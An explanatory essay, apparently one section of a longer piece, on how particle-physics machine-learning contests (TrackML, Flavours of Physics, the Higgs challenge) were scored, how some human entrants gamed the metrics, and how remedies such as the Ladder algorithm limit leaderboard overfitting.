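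The computing bill also depends on how many seconds are saved, whereas the formula mainly rewards the ratio of the old time to the new. For 10 billion events a year, with both cores busy, halving the winner's time would free about 180 processor cores. Halving the fourth entry's time would free about 4,300, or 24 times as many, but under the formula it is worth only about one and a half times as much accuracy as halving the winner's. Once a program is fast enough to run on a few hundred cores, a laboratory would probably care more about the particles it still misses than about further speed.

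### Two ways to find tracks

Gorbunov called his program Mikado, after the game in which players remove sticks from a pile one at a time without disturbing the rest. The program goes through each event 60 times. The first passes look only for fast particles, whose tracks are almost straight, and accept only tracks that meet strict conditions. It then removes the hits on those tracks, which leaves fewer possible combinations for the next pass. Later passes look for more strongly curved tracks and accept shorter ones.

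In each pass, the program starts from two or three hits on chosen layers, fits a helix through three of them and looks for the next hit where the helix crosses the next layer. It sorts the hits on every layer into a grid, so each search has to check only four cells. This lets the program run 60 passes in about half a second.

Emeliyanov's program, FASTrack, goes through the data only three times. It first joins pairs of hits that could belong to the same particle. A particle that crosses a sensor at a shallow angle sets off a longer row of cells, so FASTrack uses the length of the row to limit the particle's possible directions and avoid testing every pair.

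The program then joins pairs that share a hit into a network and looks for long chains. It first numbers every pair 1. If a pair has the same number as a connected pair closer to the beam, its number goes up by 1, and the program repeats this step until nothing changes. Each pair's number is then the length of the longest chain leading inwards from it. The program starts from the pairs with the highest numbers and follows connected pairs whose numbers drop by 1 at each step, which avoids most dead ends. Finally, it extends the tracks to layers it has not yet used and looks for missing hits.

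Neither program relies on machine learning for its core method, although both learn settings from the training data. Kunze's uses small neural networks to choose promising pairs and triplets of hits, but builds tracks with a method adapted from the 2018 winner, Top Quarks. The organisers had wanted to bring in ideas from computer science, but Emeliyanov's slides quote them calling the winner and runner-up "our own HEP [high-energy physics] tracking experts".

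### The runner-up found more particles

After the contest, the organisers repeated the physics check from 2018 and compared the entries by efficiency, the share of particles found.

The order broadly held except at the top, where Emeliyanov's efficiency was consistently higher than Gorbunov's, although their accuracy scores were almost the same. Emeliyanov's slides show the largest advantage for slow particles, whose tracks curve most and are hardest to find.

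Amrouche and colleagues explain that FASTrack's tracks were typically missing more hits. The accuracy score counts hits, so a program that misses some particles can make up for it by finding more of the hits on the tracks it does find. If all hits had equal weight, a program that found 90% of the particles with all their hits would score the same as one that found every particle with 90% of its hits.

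How Gorbunov tuned his program may help explain the difference. In *Mikado approach for the TrackML tracking challenge*, he advises optimising each pass "for purity, not for efficiency". His passes gave priority to long tracks, for example by looking for fast particles with at least 10 hits before those with 9 or 8. He chose settings that balanced the tracks found in a pass against hits lost or wrongly assigned, because a mistake in an early pass removes hits that later passes need.

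Which program is better depends on how the tracks will be used. If physicists use them as they are, missing hits make the estimates of a particle's momentum and origin less precise. FASTrack would have the advantage if another program were going to complete the tracks. Finding at least part of every track is then more important, because the second program can add missing hits but may have no way to recover a missing particle.

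Emeliyanov would not necessarily have won under a formula that used efficiency instead of accuracy. If Gorbunov's efficiency had been 90%, Emeliyanov would have needed a lead of about 2 percentage points to make up for his slower program. First place depended on counting hits rather than particles only if the gap in efficiency was that large. Even so, the accuracy score did not distinguish between two programs with different strengths.

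The organisers did not study the fake rate in depth. They argued that because each hit could belong to only one track, programs with high efficiency also tended to have few fake tracks. This argument is reasonable for comparing a program that finds 94% of particles with one that finds 70%. It is less useful for comparing two programs with similar scores, particularly when one of them accepts almost anything in its final passes.

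### Losses that cost almost nothing

The efficiency plots also showed a loss above 8 GeV for all seven programs. The same loss had appeared in 2018, but it was now larger. It was still unexplained, though the organisers suspected that shortcuts taken to save time were the cause.

The formula gave entrants little reason to avoid such shortcuts. Missing a tenth of these rare particles would lower accuracy by at most about 0.05 percentage points, while for the winner a 2% cut in running time raised the score as much as a gain of about 0.06 points in accuracy. A shortcut could therefore make up for the lost accuracy by saving as little time as the error in measuring running time. Physicists would judge the same shortcut very differently, because rare fast particles may be the ones they are looking for.

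Efficiency also fell rapidly for particles that started farther from the beam, because programs save time by assuming that particles come from the centre. The score excluded secondary particles, which made this assumption even safer for entrants. A group searching for particles that travel some distance before decaying would need to retest the programs or change their settings.

The plots also revealed a programming fault. Like one of the 2018 entries, FASTrack and Mikado lost some particles where the angle around the beam wraps from +π to −π. The dips appeared on opposite sides of this line for positively and negatively charged particles because they curve in opposite directions. Kunze's program had similar dips at an angle of zero.

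Gorbunov had tried to prevent the problem by copying hits from each edge of his grid to the opposite edge, but a small loss remained. A physicist who has seen such a dip on a plot should find it much easier to fix than a weakness in the method itself.

The leading programs improved at tracking particles that were close together. In 2018 even the winner lost efficiency when two particles flew out side by side, but in the second contest the top three programs did equally well at every distance to the nearest neighbour. The accuracy score did not directly reward this ability in either contest, so the result supports the organisers' view that programs with high scores also tend to be good by other measures. The relationship is uneven, however, because the leaders got worse above 8 GeV, where the score also gave almost no reward for doing well.

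### Seven entries and a simplified detector

About 150 people registered for the second contest, according to Emeliyanov, but only three had scored above zero after the first three months. The organisers had planned to close it in October 2018 but extended it to March 2019. Gorbunov joined late and won with only four scoring submissions, which gave him little opportunity to overfit the leaderboard.

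Even the seven scoring entries were not fully independent. Sharad's only submission gave the same result as Vicennial's first, and Kunze built on the program that won in 2018. Amrouche and colleagues blame the low turnout partly on the cut-offs, which made it hard to get any score, and partly on the apparent need to write fast C++ code when most Kaggle entrants prefer Python. Codalab was also less popular than Kaggle and lacked the points that Kaggle users collect across contests.

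The contest had only seven scoring entries, so it could identify the best of those seven but gave little idea of what else was possible. It did not test whether someone could have made outrunner's accurate but very slow neural network practical. The organisers write that nobody thought the network promising enough to reuse.

The data were also simplified. In a real detector, two particles sometimes pass so close together that their signals merge into one hit. The simulation left this out, and the organisers estimated in their report on the first contest that such merging would affect fewer than 0.5% of cases. The simulated sensors formed plain cylinders and discs, without the more complicated shapes, cables and cooling tubes of a real detector. Every event contained the same kind of collision, one that produced top quarks. The organisers did not expect a more complex detector to require radically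 different methods.

As in 2018, there was no direct comparison with the LHC experiments' own programs. The winner seemed about ten times faster, but nobody yet knew whether the new methods would work as well in the full ATLAS and CMS software. The contest could not answer this, so the experiments had to test the methods themselves.

### ATLAS adopted the runner-up's method

The ATLAS experiment adopted one of the leading methods, FASTrack. *Deployment of a Graph-Based Track Seeder for the ATLAS Phase-II Tracking Upgrade* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) traces the experiment's new program for finding the beginnings of tracks back to this method. Developers first added the method to ATLAS's own software, then rewrote it for ACTS, a set of tracking programs that different experiments can share. To prepare for the upgraded LHC, ATLAS has made it the default for this step in its offline software,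 which processes recorded collisions.

The new program does only part of what FASTrack did in the contest. It finds short chains of hits, called seeds, in the innermost part of the detector, and a second program extends them into full tracks. ATLAS's older method starts from groups of three hits and often produces several seeds for the same particle. The new program usually produces a single longer seed, which leaves fewer duplicates to remove.

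The authors tested both on simulated top-quark events with about 200 collisions each. They also measured how much of the gain came from the new seeding method and how much from the rest of the ACTS software:

| Software | Seeding method | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| Older ATLAS software | Groups of three hits | 8.60 seconds |
| ACTS | Groups of three hits | 1.39 seconds |
| ACTS | Method derived from FASTrack | 0.67 seconds |

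The last version is about 13 times faster than the first, but most of that gain came from moving to ACTS, which made the software six times faster. Replacing the seeding method then doubled the speed of the whole process. Seeding time alone fell almost fivefold, from 860 to 180 milliseconds.

A separate comparison gave a similar result. Preston (2026), in *GBTSv3 implementation in ACTS*, ran the two seeding methods outside ATLAS's software on 2,000 simulated events. The new method cut seeding time from 226 to 50 milliseconds per event and made the step that completes the tracks 1.5 times faster.

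ATLAS accepted some losses in return. The new method found seeds for about 1 to 1.5% fewer particles than the older ATLAS software. The gap was similar at all the momenta ATLAS plotted, with no sign of the larger loss for fast particles that the contest results might have suggested. At shallow angles to the beam, the new method found more particles than the old one, but ATLAS's new software also produced more fake tracks there. Estimates of where particles started were slightly less precise, and the developers are still working on this. ATLAS weighed speed against accuracy using separate measurements instead of a formula.

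The contest measures are still relevant to this new use. FASTrack was good at finding particles, even when its tracks lacked some hits, and a seeding program needs that ability. The accuracy score hid this advantage over Mikado because missing hits lowered the score. However, ATLAS compared FASTrack only with the method ATLAS already used, so the tests do not show whether FASTrack would make a better seeding program than Mikado.

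ATLAS may also have chosen FASTrack for reasons outside the contest. Emeliyanov works at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain, and Preston credits him with developing the new seeding program and its later updates. He also had long experience with the approach. A 2002 paper he co-wrote, which ATLAS cites, used the same numbering method for tracking at another experiment, HERA-B. A method whose author stays to maintain it has a clear advantage over one that other people must first learn.

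Mikado would also take more work to adapt. According to Gorbunov's slides, it has 18,000 settings (60 × 300), and the automatic tuning still needs some manual help. Emeliyanov says that tuning takes several days on a 40-core machine. The contest did not count tuning in the running time, but an experiment would have to tune Mikado for its own detector and perhaps again when conditions changed. The FASTrack-based program needs retraining too, but ATLAS could learn which layers to connect from 100,000 simulated events with one particle each.

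Chitlangia's *Implementation and Optimisation in ACTS of algorithms exposed in TrackML challenge* describes a student project that transferred the other leading methods (Mikado, Kunze's program and the 2018 winner) to ACTS. The project also tested another way to tune Mikado's settings. It shows that people could run the programs outside the contest, but this is much weaker evidence than adoption by an experiment.

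FASTrack's descendant may also be used in the trigger, the system that decides which collisions to keep while the detector is running. Wynne's *Regional reconstruction of tracks for the ATLAS Event Filter using GPU accelerators* lists graph-based seeding as a demonstrated improvement for this system. According to ACTS's *Graph-Based Track Seeding*, a version for graphics processors already exists. The documentation also describes how the program copies entries near the ±π line so that searches can cross it, which deals with the problem behind the dips in the contest plots, but it still lists the program as experimental.

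Many researchers have also reused the contest data. *HEPTv2* (2026) calls TrackML a widely used benchmark and tests a new neural network on it. The test uses only data from the innermost part of the detector, as several earlier studies did. These studies show that the data are still useful for comparing methods, but they do not test whether the contest picked the right winner.

ATLAS's adoption of FASTrack is better evidence, because its developers used a more detailed detector and had to rely on the result. But their tests used simulated collisions, and they measured efficiency only for particles above 1 GeV, whereas the contest included much slower ones. They are still studying how well the method works when sensors fail or are slightly out of place. The older method's duplicate seeds could help then, because if one seed is lost, another may still lead to the particle.

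## Flavours of Physics 2015: perfect scores from models of no use to physicists

In 2015, physicists from LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, asked Kaggle's entrants to help them look for taus decaying into three muons. The tau is a much heavier relative of the electron, and the muon lies between them in mass. Standard theory predicts a rate of around one in 10⁵⁵ for this decay, so even a few would be evidence of new physics. Some extensions of the theory put the rate as high as one in 100 million. Nobody has found such a decay. *Search for τ⁻→μ⁻μ⁺μ⁻ decays at the LHCb experiment with Run 2 data* (LHCb collaboration, 2026) describes the most recent search, which put the rate below about one in 50 million.

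Flavours of Physics ran from July to October 2015 and offered $15,000 to the top three, according to CERN Courier's *LHCb awards physics prizes for its Kaggle competition* (2016). It drew 673 teams and more than 10,000 submissions. Entrants gave each event a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for events that looked more like the decay. The leading teams reached the maximum score of 1.0 with programs that LHCb could not have used. The score did not hold up when physicists checked it, unlike the TrackML accuracy score, which later did.

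### Simulated decays and real background

A classifier, a program that sorts events into classes, learns from examples of each class. Nobody had a real example of the decay, so the organisers simulated the signal. The background included real events in which the combined mass of the three particles was somewhat above or below the tau's. The organisers left out real events close to the tau's mass because those might have included the decay itself. *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics* (Baalouch, Poli and colleagues, 2019) reports 67,533 training examples, 62% of them signal.

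This gave entrants two shortcuts. Simulations are imperfect, so a program could do well by recognising simulated events, whether or not it had learned anything about tau decays. It could also use the gap in the background, since all the signal had a mass near 1,777 MeV and almost no background did.

The organisers removed the mass from the test files, but entrants could calculate it from the momenta of the three particles, or from the tau's lifetime and the distance it flew. Gaitan (2016), in *Data Doping Solution for "Flavour of Physics" challenge*, measured how much this helped. XGBoost, a popular program that builds decision trees, scored 0.85 with the raw measurements and 0.9975 with the mass calculated from the momenta.

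Neither shortcut works in a real search. There, every event is real, and plenty of background has the same mass as the tau.

### Two tests and a score

The organisers had foreseen both problems, so a submission had to pass two tests before it received a score.

The agreement test used a control decay, a well-studied process that looks similar in the detector. In this process, a particle called the D<sub>s</sub> decays into a pion and a phi, and the phi decays into two muons. Physicists had 8,205 simulated examples and 322,942 real ones. The test compared the classifier's outputs for the two groups using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) value:

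KS = max |*F*(simulated) − *F*(real)|

Here *F* is the share of events with an output below a given cut-off, and KS is the largest gap between the simulated and real shares at any cut-off. KS had to be below 0.09. If 70% of the simulated control decays had outputs below 0.8 but only 60% of the real ones did, the gap would be 0.10 and the submission would fail.

Physicists care about this because they use simulation to estimate efficiency, here the share of tau decays that a classifier would keep. They need that figure to turn a number of events into a decay rate. In *τ → µµµ in LHCb*, a talk given during the contest, Chrząszcz (2015) explained how LHCb corrects the simulated figure with the control decay. Suppose a classifier keeps 50% of simulated tau decays, 40% of simulated control decays and 36% of real ones. The corrected efficiency for tau decays is 50% × 36/40, or 45%.

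The second test checked whether the output depended on mass. Physicists look for the decay by plotting the masses of the events they have selected. Real decays would form a peak at the tau's mass, on top of background that they estimate from either side. A classifier that favours events near that mass can create a false peak from background alone. The organisers therefore divided events into mass ranges and calculated a Cramer-von Mises (CvM) value for each:

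CvM = ∫ (*F*(all) − *F*(range))² d*F*(all)

The value is zero if outputs in that range have the same distribution as outputs overall. The average over all ranges had to be below 0.002.

The competition ranked submissions that passed both tests by a weighted area under the ROC curve. To use a classifier, a physicist chooses a cut-off and keeps the events with outputs above it. A lower cut-off keeps more signal but also more background. The ROC curve plots the share of signal kept against the share of background kept at every possible cut-off. The unweighted area under it equals the chance that a random signal event gets a higher output than a random background event. If two signal events get 0.9 and 0.6 and two background events get 0.7 and 0.2, the signal event has the higher output in three of the four possible pairs, so the area is 0.75. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for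 guessing.

The contest gave more weight to the part of the curve where very little background gets through, because a search for a rare decay is most sensitive there. This score was still a proxy for the limit LHCb could set on the decay rate using a classifier. LHCb would normally calculate that limit directly, but Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin say that this took too much computing for a contest.

### How to reach 1.0

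Gaitan, a former particle physicist, showed how little work it took to get past the tests. He first built a classifier that used the calculated mass and every other variable, including the badly simulated ones. It separated signal from background almost perfectly and failed both tests by a wide margin. He then replaced each output *p* with

*p*′ = 0.99 × *p*⁵⁰⁰⁰ + 0.01 × a random number

Raising outputs to a power preserves their order, so it doesn't change the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on order. But it pushes all except the very highest outputs almost to zero. An output of 0.9999 becomes about 0.6, while 0.99 becomes a number with 21 zeros after the decimal point. The random term then outweighs any output that started below about 0.999. Nearly all the control decays started below that level, so their outputs were now noise, which has the same distribution in simulated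 and real data.

Wójcik (2015), in *Flavours of Physics*, describes reaching fourth place by a different method. His original classifier passed both tests and scored 0.980. He then mixed in a second function, with a weight of only 8.5%, that peaked at the tau's mass and fell to half its height 11 MeV away.

| Classifier | Score | KS (limit 0.09) | CvM (limit 0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaitan, mass and all variables | 0.99999 | 0.223 | 0.0848 |
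| Gaitan, same classifier after the power trick | 0.99999 | 0.009 | 0.0014 |
| Wójcik, before adding mass | 0.980 | 0.058 | 0.0011 |
| Wójcik, after adding mass | 0.9998 | 0.058 | 0.0019 |

Gaitan called his own high-scoring version "useless for physics" because it only exploited the gap in the background. It would also have ruined LHCb's efficiency correction, because any useful cut-off would have left almost no control decays, real or simulated, from which to calculate the ratio.

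The organisers, Likhomanenko, Chrząszcz and colleagues, report in *"Flavours of Physics" challenge* that the teams in first and third place used the power trick. They also note that entrants could pass the mass test while favouring a narrow window around the tau's mass, because the test averaged over all mass ranges. Suppose there are 100 ranges, with a CvM value of 0.001 in 98 of them and 0.04 in the two nearest the tau. The average is 0.0018, which is under the limit of 0.002, although two ranges are at 20 times that limit. The organisers suggested using the maximum instead of the average, which would have caught this.

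### Why passing the agreement test proved so little

A better formula would not have fixed the agreement test so easily. Gilles Louppe and Tim Head found a general way around the test during the contest, and their entry, which was not competing for a prize, led the leaderboard for about a month. *Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier's performance in high energy physics applications* (Louppe and Head, 2016) describes the method. It trains one program to recognise control decays and another to separate signal from background by any means, including exploiting faults in the simulation. It then gives random outputs to anything that looks like a control decay and uses the second program for everything else.

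They also showed that this can happen without any intention to cheat. They made up a small data set with three variables. The first differed between simulated and real events but was useless for telling real signal from real background. The second did separate signal from background, and the third only separated control events from the rest. They then generated 2,000 small random decision trees and kept the highest-scoring one that passed the agreement test. It had a KS value of 0.058 and an apparent area under the curve of 0.986. On real signal, which they could produce because they had invented the data, the area was 0.910. The winning tree used the third variable to pass the agreement test on control events, and the first to raise its score by separating simulated from real events everywhere else.

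The test checks how a classifier treats control decays, but physicists need to limit what it does with tau decays. Passing is evidence about tau decays only if the classifier treats both kinds of event in the same way. Classifiers in the contest could treat them differently, because the D<sub>s</sub> is almost 200 MeV heavier than the tau and the two could be distinguished by their calculated mass. Picking the highest score among entries that pass makes the problem worse, since it favours classifiers that stay within the limit only on control decays.

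Passing the test is some reassurance about a classifier that physicists built without trying to beat it, and failing is a clear warning about any classifier. Louppe and Head therefore went too far when they wrote, in an earlier version of their slides *Classification with a control channel*, that a pass gives no information about a classifier. But even an honest pass allowed large errors. At a strict cut-off, a classifier could keep 10% of simulated control decays and 2% of real ones. The gap of 0.08 is within the limit, yet the simulated efficiency is five times the real one.

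The organisers knew about the loophole during the contest. They considered stopping it to fix the data and the metric, but found it hard to define what they wanted in strict mathematical terms, and instead warned entrants on the forum. They later proposed comparing a classifier's scores for simulated signal and simulated control decays. This would have exposed Gaitan's trick, which gave one group scores near 1 and the other scores near 0, but they still thought it would be hard to make any such test "hack-proof".

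### Two ideas that physicists liked

The organisers had planned for this risk by setting up a separate physics prize, which LHCb physicists on the organising committee would award to the most useful model. *Physics Prize Flavours of Physics Challange* (Chrząszcz, 2015) lists the criteria: simplicity or originality, computing requirements, suitability for everyday use, and performance with few training examples. The organisers examined the top 20 participants' solutions and found several that had avoided the tricks. In the end, they awarded two prizes of $2,000 each.

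One went to Gaitan for a method he called data doping. He left out the mass and any variables from which it could easily be calculated, and added a few thousand simulated control decays to the training data, labelled as background. A classifier that marked events as signal because they looked simulated would get these wrong, which reduced the benefit of relying on faults in the simulation. With 3,960 added events, the classifier scored 0.9893, with a KS value of 0.087 and a CvM value of 0.0011.

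Doping assumes that the simulation has the same faults for both decays. A sufficiently complex classifier could also learn to recognise the added events and keep exploiting the faults for tau decays. Gaitan limited the classifier's complexity, adjusted the number of added events and left out the mass, which was the easiest way to tell the two decays apart. He described the result as "probably good for physics", which seems about right.

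The other prize went to Alexander Rakhlin, who adapted a trained model to the control decay. He trained 20 neural networks on the tau data using all the variables. He then trained another network to reproduce their combined output, giving it that output and the original measurements as inputs. Finally, he adjusted this network's weights, using a search method based on the score and both test values, until it passed the tests. The score fell only in the third decimal place.

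Chrząszcz praised this approach for dealing with imperfect simulation and small samples. But the small drop in score could be a bad sign. The first networks were free to exploit the simulation, and the last one had enough information to tell control decays from tau decays, so it might have corrected its behaviour only on the control decays. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin point out that Rakhlin's method can restrict how far the last network moves from its starting point, but that doesn't show whether the correction also applies to tau decays.

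Baalouch and colleagues later used the contest data to train a network to classify events while penalising it for carrying information that separated simulated control decays from real ones. Its KS value was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on simulated signal was 84.0% instead of 88.1%. The true loss in accuracy may be smaller, since the ordinary network could have gained some of its four-point lead by spotting which events were simulated. Baalouch and colleagues concluded that their classifier was unbiased, but an agreement test can't establish that, for the reasons Louppe and Head gave.

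### Were the judges better than the score?

A physicist can rule out a bad entry by reading its program. If the program calculates the tau's mass, or raises its outputs to the power of 5,000, LHCb can't use it. This takes expertise but very little personal judgement, and another physicist could check the conclusion.

Choosing the best of the remaining entries was much more subjective. The published reasons for the two awards are only a few lines each and include no common measurements of the candidates. Nobody had real decays of a tau into three muons on which to compare Gaitan's method with Rakhlin's. The judges also started from the ranking they were meant to correct. Wójcik's two scores show that a team lost points by refusing to use the mass, and if that put it outside the top 20, the judges may never have read its work.

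With a score, all 673 teams are at least judged by the same criterion, which they know in advance. It would have been unfair to take the main prizes away from teams that had done what the published rules rewarded, so a separate prize was a sensible compromise, though the prize was small. Likhomanenko and colleagues advised future organisers to make special prizes at least as large as those for the ranking, and to test the metric thoroughly before opening a contest.

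LHCb's own analysts use the control decay to correct their simulation. Like the contestants, they trained classifiers on simulated signal and real background for the 2026 search, but they had no threshold to stay below. They measured how simulated and real control decays differed and reweighted the simulation to match, so that a kind of event twice as common in real data as in the simulation would count double. They then corrected the small remaining differences in the classifiers' outputs and included the uncertainty of these corrections in the final limit. Louppe and Head had recommended reweighting in 2016.

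A contest can move in this direction by scoring entrants' estimates of uncertainty. FAIR Universe, a later contest on Higgs boson data, asked entrants for a range of values for the strength of a signal. The range had to be as narrow as possible while containing the true value close to 68.27% of the time, so a program that relied too heavily on a faulty simulation would lose points for missing the true value too often. The organisers varied six possible sources of error, such as the energy scale of the detector and the amount of background, so entrants had no reason to guard against any others.

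## The Higgs contest of 2014 and overfitting across Kaggle

The year before Flavours of Physics, Kaggle hosted the Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge. Entrants had to distinguish collisions in which a Higgs boson had decayed into two taus from collisions that looked similar. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin report close to 2,000 participants, a Kaggle record at the time. The training set had 250,000 events with 30 measurements each, and the organisers held back more than half a million more for testing. Signal and background both came from simulation, so a program gained nothing by recognising simulated events.

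The metric caused less trouble than the one LHCb used a year later. The weak point was the public leaderboard, whose leader finished eighth.

### A score in standard deviations

Each program marked some events as signal. The organisers then calculated how many signal events (*s*) and background events (*b*) an experiment should expect among the marked ones, using weights that scaled the simulation to the data the LHC collected in 2012. They combined the two numbers into the approximate median significance, or AMS:

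AMS = √(2 × [(*s* + *b* + 10) × ln(1 + *s*/(*b* + 10)) − *s*])

The result estimates the size of the signal in standard deviations of the background count. Suppose a program selects 200 signal events and 2,500 background events. The background count has a standard deviation of about √2,500 = 50, so the 200 signal events amount to roughly four standard deviations. The full formula gives 3.94. Physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery.

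The 10 in the formula stops entrants from winning by selecting very few events. A program that kept 5 signal events and 0.1 background events would score 5.5 without the 10 and 1.5 with it.

Luck can still affect the AMS. In the first example, if 4% less background got through, the AMS would rise from 3.94 to 4.02. A team that tries enough settings will eventually find one that happens to let through slightly less background than expected in the public data. The top ten scores were very close, so gains this small could change the order.

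### From first to eighth

After the contest, the organisers plotted the AMS of several leading entries at every possible cut-off, on both the public and the private data. The team leading the public leaderboard, headed by Luboš Motl, had a sharp peak in its public curve but no peak in the same place in its private curve. The team had said openly that it was adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. A better classifier should raise the curve on both sets of data and over a range of cut-offs. A narrow spike on one set probably comes from a few events that happened to fall on the right side of the cut-off.

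The winner, Gábor Melis, averaged the outputs of several neural networks. His public curve was fairly flat, and his private curve was above the others almost everywhere. He thought his advantage came from careful nested cross-validation, in which an entrant repeatedly sets aside part of the training data, chooses settings using only the rest, and measures the result on the part set aside. This lets the entrant judge changes without relying on the public leaderboard.

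The organisers also used the bootstrap to check the final order. Melis was clearly first, and second and third could have swapped places, but both were clearly ahead of fourth. The private leaderboard was therefore reliable at the top, even though the wrong team had led the public one.

Melis's score of 3.81 has also held up. A later researcher tried many newer techniques and reached the same score, though with much faster training. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin think claims of much higher scores are most likely due to overfitting. Such claims are hard to check because the organisers eventually released all 818,238 events with their answers and held none back for testing. Some later users gave their programs the event weights as an input, which almost reveals whether an event is signal.

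### XGBoost came 45th

Tianqi Chen and Bing Xu finished 45th. Early in the contest they had released XGBoost, the decision-tree program that Gaitan later used in Flavours of Physics, and they helped other entrants use it. Many did, including some in the top ten. A jury gave Chen and Xu a special prize for this.

XGBoost became the contest's most widely used result. Bönisch and Losaria analysed the code that Kaggle users had shared since 2015 and found that XGBoost dominated contest entries until about 2017, when a similar program called LightGBM began to replace it. Physicists also adopted XGBoost because it is fast and classifies well.

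XGBoost placed 45th out of nearly 2,000, a good result, but nobody could have guessed from it that this was the program most worth keeping. The leaderboard compared finished entries on one data set. It did not measure how easily other people could use a program or how well it would do on other problems, and XGBoost's rank did not reflect the higher-ranked entries that used it. Chen and Xu had the most useful tool, but the jury's prize did not mean that the ranking was wrong, since Melis had the best classifier for this task. The physics prize in Flavours of Physics did partly mean that the ranking there was wrong.

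### How coin flips can climb a leaderboard

Motl's team started with a good classifier and adjusted it, but the effect of feedback is easier to calculate for a team with no classifier. Picking the highest-scoring of many lists of coin flips raises the visible score only a little. Blum and Hardt describe a much more effective method, which combines the lists that scored well. The constants below come from a bell-curve approximation.

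1. The team submits *k* lists of random answers to *n* yes-or-no cases. A list gets *n*/2 right on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2.
2. The team keeps the lists that scored above half, which leaves about *k*/2. The upper half of a bell curve lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, so a kept list has about 0.4√*n* extra right answers. Its chance of being right on any one case is 1/2 + 0.4/√*n*.
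3. For each case, the team submits the majority answer of the kept lists. Right votes outnumber wrong ones by 0.4*k*/√*n* on average. The standard deviation of this lead is √(*k*/2), or about 0.7√*k*.
4. The average lead is therefore about 0.56√(*k*/*n*) standard deviations. Near the centre of a bell curve, each standard deviation adds about 0.4 to the probability, so the majority is right with a probability of about 1/2 + 0.23√(*k*/*n*).

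Each list has only a tiny advantage, but the combined advantage grows in proportion to *k*, while the noise grows only with √*k*. With 4,000 public cases and 400 submissions, the combined list gets about 57% right on the public leaderboard, whereas the best single list would get about 52%. With 1,600 submissions, the combined list reaches about 64%. On the private cases it still gets 50%, because the team has learned nothing about them.

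Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt show that the method for overfitting the leaderboard still works as long as the rounding is finer than about 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 cases. Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places, which is much finer than that.

Few entrants would do this on purpose, since it cannot win a prize. But a team that averages several models and keeps only those that raised its public score is doing a milder version of the same thing, and may then choose the wrong model as its final entry.

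### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder, which tells a team its new score only if it clearly beats the old one. For a contest scored by error rate, it works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a step size, such as 0.01, and set the team's best error to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, the server calculates its error on the public cases.
3. If the error is lower than the team's best by more than one step, the server rounds it to the nearest step and shows it as the new best.
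4. Otherwise the server shows the old best again and reveals nothing else about the new submission.

Suppose a team's best error is 0.20. Submissions with errors of 0.195 and 0.30 both get the answer 0.20, while one with 0.187 gets 0.19. The coin-flip team can no longer sort its lists into those slightly above and slightly below average, because nearly all of them get the same answer.

Blum and Hardt prove a limit on how misleading the displayed score can become. They define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any time in the contest, between the displayed best and the true error of the best submission so far. With a suitable step size, this gap is very likely to be at most a constant times

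(ln(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>

The proof relies on counting the different score histories a team could see. A history records only when the displayed score improved and what the new values were. With a step of 0.01, the score can improve only about 100 times. This limits how many different submissions the feedback could lead a team to make, and a test set of reasonable size can score all of them accurately.

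The limit holds for any strategy and any number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √(*k*/*n*) by ten, but with 4,000 cases it raises the Ladder's limit by only 11%. But the limit is loose. For 100 submissions and 4,000 cases, the expression is 0.15 before multiplying by the constant, and leading entries are rarely 15 percentage points apart. The limit explains why the Ladder resists repeated feedback, but organisers could not use it to decide whether first place was secure. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can always do better than a constant times √(ln(*k*)/*n*).

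Organisers would find it hard to choose one step size for a whole contest, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the old best case by case, and requires the new error to be lower by more than the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*. If two programs disagree on 180 of 3,600 yes-or-no cases, the required improvement is about 0.37 percentage points, or 14 cases. A new program that is right on 100 of the 180 leads by 20 cases and gets a new score, while one that is right on 95 leads by only 10 and does not. This is a lenient test, at a significance level of roughly 15%, and Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated testing.

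They tried this version in two experiments. In the first, they adapted the coin-flip method to work better against the Ladder and ran it on 4,000 public cases. The ordinary leaderboard greatly overrated the combined list, while the Ladder's score was off by no more than expected from the luckiest of *k* random lists.

The second experiment used real submissions to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, which had 200 teams, 3,600 public cases and 8,400 private ones. It reran the contest with the Ladder on the 1,785 submissions that could be processed. The rankings hardly changed. In the private top ten, 6th and 8th place swapped, and on the public leaderboard the entries in 5th, 6th and 7th place moved to 7th, 5th and 6th. None of these differences was statistically significant.

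The contest had almost no overfitting to prevent, so the rerun shows only that the Ladder would have done little harm, not that it would have helped. The rerun also did not test how entrants would have behaved with less feedback, because they could see the full scores when they made their submissions.

The same data also show that a rank can mean little. Blum and Hardt took the top ten public submissions and compared the first with each of the others on the 8,400 private cases. After correcting for multiple tests, they found that the first differed significantly from only the 8th and 9th.

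### Ten rounds against 40 cases

Medical contests often have only a few hundred patients. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found that the Ladder can fail badly on test sets of this size. They used data from an Alzheimer's disease contest in DREAM, a biomedical series that several of them had helped to run. Contestants had to predict patients' scores on a memory and thinking test from brain-scan measurements. The researchers shuffled these scores among the 628 people, so any apparent success in predicting them had to be luck.

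Their first method was similar to the coin-flip one. An attacker submits one simple model for each brain measurement, then combines the measurements that scored best. The Ladder resisted this well. Their second method uses the information the Ladder does reveal. The attacker again submits one model per measurement, but notes which one last improved the displayed score. The next round pairs that measurement with each of the others, the following round adds a third, and so on.

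A simulated example used 1,000 measurements of 120 people, about 40 of them in the public test set. None of the measurements was really related to the outcome. After ten rounds, the Ladder showed an error of about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1, but the expected error on new people was still close to 1.

The attack needs almost 10,000 submissions, so a daily limit would stop it. It is also consistent with Blum and Hardt's proof, which guarantees very little for 40 cases. But organisers should not rely on the Ladder to replace submission limits when the test set is small.

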